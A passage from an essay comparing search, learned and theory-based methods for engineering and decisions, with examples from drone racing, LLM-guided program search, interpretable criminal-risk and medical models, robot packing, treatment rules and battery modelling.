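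Swift's policy came from a model-free method, which used about 100 million simulated steps and took less than an hour on one computer. The trials took little time because they ran in a simulator built on known physics, with the equations of rigid-body motion and models of the motors and air resistance. The researchers then corrected the simulator with measurements from about 50 seconds of real flight. Separate human-designed software worked out the drone's position. The researchers therefore supplied a detailed theory of flight and used the search to find a way to race.

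Yunlong Song and colleagues trained a controller for racing drones that coped better with errors in the physics than a conventionally designed one did. Their drone reached 108 km/h and accelerated at more than 12 g. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), they attribute the learned controller's success to a better objective, rather than a better way of optimising the same one. The conventional approach makes the problem manageable by splitting it into planning a path and following it, but following the path closely isn't quite the same as finishing quickly. The network was rewarded for progress, which is much closer to what a racing team wants. A year's work on better equations might therefore not have produced the same result.

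This is a good reason to use model-free learning when people can say what they want but how they usually divide up the problem gets in the way. It also suggests that a control method that optimised progress directly might recover much of the difference.

Kaufmann and colleagues hadn't trained Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit a gate and carry on if the drone still works. They also note that its vision relied on the surroundings looking much as they had during data collection.

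### Hypotheses and evolution in program search

A designer who uses a language model to write candidates can prompt it to work like a scientist, with hypotheses and predictions, or just prompt it for variations and keep the ones that score well. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) set out to show that the scientific approach works, but ended up recommending variation and selection.

The task was to find the short DNA pattern that a given protein attaches to. In each round, the model had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, and then explain any difference between prediction and result. A second agent suggested new ways of looking at the problem when progress stalled. The system produced an algorithm called DALE, which scored 0.842 on data for 132 proteins, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803, and DALE ran 11 times faster.

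Smith then removed parts of the procedure to find out which ones mattered. Each of the ten versions had ten runs of 15 scored attempts. For comparison, Smith had the same language model, GLM-4.7, write programs with no memory of earlier attempts, and also ran three evolutionary frameworks on the task, including an open version of AlphaEvolve. The held-out data covered 53 proteins.

| Set-up | Search score after 15 attempts | Best program on held-out data |
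|---|---|---|
| Full scientific procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Independent programs, best of 15 | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Evolutionary frameworks | no equivalent figure | 0.852–0.862 |

The full procedure did worse during the search than 15 independent attempts and used over seven times as much text. The model also predicted scores poorly. Actual scores fell within its predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and most of the misses were below the range. But the best programs from all these set-ups had similar scores on held-out data. The highest score, 0.882, came from an evolutionary framework to which Smith had added some text about how to approach the problem.

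These figures don't establish that evolution is better than hypotheses. The frameworks ran with different budgets, and choosing the best of many programs by held-out score partly selects for luck. The evidence also comes from one person testing one problem with one language model. Smith preregistered the comparisons assuming that removing parts wouldn't help, and properly labels the opposite result as exploratory. The experiment does show fairly well that the written hypotheses didn't improve the score. The language model had probably already learned the relevant theory, since the algorithm it wrote relies partly on two well-known techniques.

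Searching harder also led to overfitting. In one run, held-out performance rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the program adapted to the search data. Several programs with nearly perfect search scores got about 0.6 on the held-out data or returned no answer. Someone running a search like this should therefore set data aside from the beginning and stop when performance on that data starts to fall.

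### Rudin and London on high-stakes decisions

A bad decision about bail or surgery can ruin someone's life, which is far worse than wasting a biologist's time with a bad DNA pattern. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use models they can read for such decisions. Developers often build an opaque model and then a simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that if the explanation always matched the original, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%.

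One of her main examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Florida for a short list of rules, and the result predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

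These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant who reads them can notice if the court has recorded the wrong number of offences. Rudin objects to unreadable results, whatever method produced them. She doesn't object to search itself, since a computer search found these rules.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), however, the philosopher Alex John London argues that patients need good evidence that a medical system is accurate and reliable for a specific use, and that demanding an explanation as well could mean using a less accurate system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medical theories are often incomplete or wrong.

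The history of heart drugs supports his distrust of theory. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign that a patient may die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, so doctors had a plausible reason to prescribe them. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo in the late 1980s, more than twice as many patients died in the group that took the drugs.

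Rudin's argument is strongest when the data consist of a few meaningful quantities, such as age and number of offences. Many different models then do about equally well, and one of them is likely to be short. The argument is harder to apply to X-rays, where the input is millions of pixels. London's argument is strongest when researchers can run a trial that measures the outcome patients care about, under the conditions in which doctors will use the system.

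A test on old records can be a poor substitute. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and some of the models learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. The model would have looked accurate on past cases, but a hospital that used its prediction to send such patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers noticed the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules. London could rightly reply that a proper trial would also have exposed it, but reading the rules did so before any patient was at risk.

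Rudin and London need not disagree about cases like COMPAS, where the readable model is no less accurate. Their dispute matters when an opaque model is more accurate. In medicine, a good trial then seems to be enough reason to use it, with some monitoring afterwards. But courts owe people reasons that those people can contest, and a record of reliable predictions isn't such a reason.

### Six questions in order

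The no free lunch theorem implies that no method is best for every problem, but a few questions can narrow the choice. Their order matters because an early answer can make later questions irrelevant.

1. Can someone check the output without knowing how the search found it? A proof or a complete test makes the method's opacity almost harmless. If the only possible check is an incomplete test, the search is likely to find its gaps, and the later questions become more important.
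2. What does a trial cost? The cost includes money and time, but also harm to people and the work of resetting everything afterwards. As Zhu points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), real environments may offer no cheap trials and no accurate simulator.
3. Is a good model available? If people have one and can solve it, they should calculate the answer. If they have one but can't solve it, they can run the search inside it, as the designers of the ST5 antenna did. If they have only recorded data, they may be able to learn a model from that.
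4. Will conditions change? A search can prepare a system for changes that somebody can list and vary. For changes that nobody can list, a theory gives better grounds for predicting what will happen, provided that its own assumptions still hold.
5. Must someone explain or repair the system? If so, it's usually better to search among readable candidates from the start than to explain an unreadable winner later.
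6. Will people reuse the knowledge? A theory costs more than a single search, but they can apply it to the next problem without searching again.

### An algorithm for multiplying matrices

For the 4-by-4 scheme with 48 multiplications, the first question is almost enough to decide the choice of method. A scheme is correct if its products add up to the right answers for all possible entries, which means its coefficients must satisfy 4,096 equations. A computer can check these exactly in a moment, whether a mathematician or a search found the scheme.

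Trials also take little computation, and outside conditions don't affect arithmetic. But the computers that run the algorithm vary. A scheme with fewer multiplications may be slower on a particular chip because of its extra additions, or may produce larger rounding errors. Engineers who care about speed and accuracy should include them in the evaluator.

Nobody has to explain the scheme to a customer, and it can't break. The only reason to look for an explanation is to reuse the scheme. That was a good reason in this case, because the symmetries people found later let them remove the complex numbers. Evolutionary search is therefore the right place to start, and whoever wants to improve the result can look for the explanation.

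### A robot controller

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to pack goods of different shapes into boxes. Engineers can test a controller, but not in every situation that will arise. If an attempt takes 30 seconds, a million attempts would take almost a year nonstop, and someone would have to keep unpacking the boxes. This rules out learning from scratch on the real arm.

Engineers can model the robot arm's motion accurately, so they can use standard control methods to move it between the shelf and the box. Their equations are much less accurate for what happens when a soft bag touches a cardboard edge. For the packing itself, they could train a policy in a simulator that varies friction, weight and shape, then correct the simulator with real measurements, as Kaufmann and colleagues did. The policy may still fail on a new kind of packaging, so they should test it on goods kept out of training.

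A technician also has to repair the arm, which is easier if the system has separate parts for seeing, grasping and moving, because the technician can test each one. But dividing the task can limit performance, as Song and colleagues found with their drones, and the company may accept a somewhat slower robot that its staff can fix. If the company plans to buy a different arm every few years, a good simulator will probably be more useful than any particular policy.

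### A treatment rule

Suppose a hospital wants a rule for adjusting the drugs of patients with a dangerous infection. The only real test of a rule is what happens to patients, since no simulator of a sick person is nearly as accurate as a simulator of a drone. Most early candidates would be bad, and testing them could harm patients. The hospital therefore can't ethically run ordinary model-free learning or evolution on patients.

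The hospital could learn from past records instead, but the share of records that match a new rule falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the rule agrees with the doctors' choice 80% of the time, and each patient needs ten decisions. If the agreements are independent, only about 11% of patients (0.8 to the power of 10) received the treatment that the rule recommends at every step. The records provide little direct evidence of how the other patients would have done under the rule. Any estimate also has to deal with the problem from the pneumonia study, that doctors treat sicker patients differently.

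Conditions will change as bacteria become resistant and new drugs arrive. Doctors will have to explain the treatment to patients and overrule it when something looks wrong, and what they learn about the disease will be useful for other patients. These are all reasons to start from physiology and keep the rule short enough to read. A computer can still use the records to search among such rules.

The hospital should then test the best one in a randomised trial, because a sensible theory can fail as badly as the one behind the heart drugs did. Some trials gradually assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better. This is a cautious form of learning by trial and error, because researchers choose a few acceptable treatments in advance and stop if the results look harmful. If an opaque rule did much better than the readable one in such a trial, London's argument for using it would be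 strong.

### Combining the methods

People rarely have to choose only one method. DreamerV3 combines a learned model with model-free practice, and Swift's simulator combined equations from physics with corrections from data. Engineers can also use search to improve a robot's controller, and write and check by hand a simple program that stops the robot if it exceeds a safe speed or force. They can trust this limit without understanding the controller, though the limit protects only against the dangers they thought of.

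Another combination is to search for the model itself. *EvoSim* (Song, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes changes to the equations in a physical model of a battery, runs the new model, and compares its output with measurements. One task was to predict when fast charging starts to deposit lithium metal on an electrode, which can damage the battery. The agents started with a standard model, added an equation for the deposits, and fitted it to 14 sets of charging conditions. On six other sets, its predictions of the charge level at which deposits begin were off by 1.79 percentage points on average.

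Engineers can read the result, since it consists of equations about physical processes, and they can use it to make predictions for a charging rate nobody has tried. This gives them some of the benefits of a theory even though a search chose the equations. But six conditions are few, and they involve the same kinds of electrode as the training data. Some of the researchers also work for a battery company. An added equation can fit well and still describe the wrong process, so the engineers would need to test it on a different kind of electrode before relying on it.
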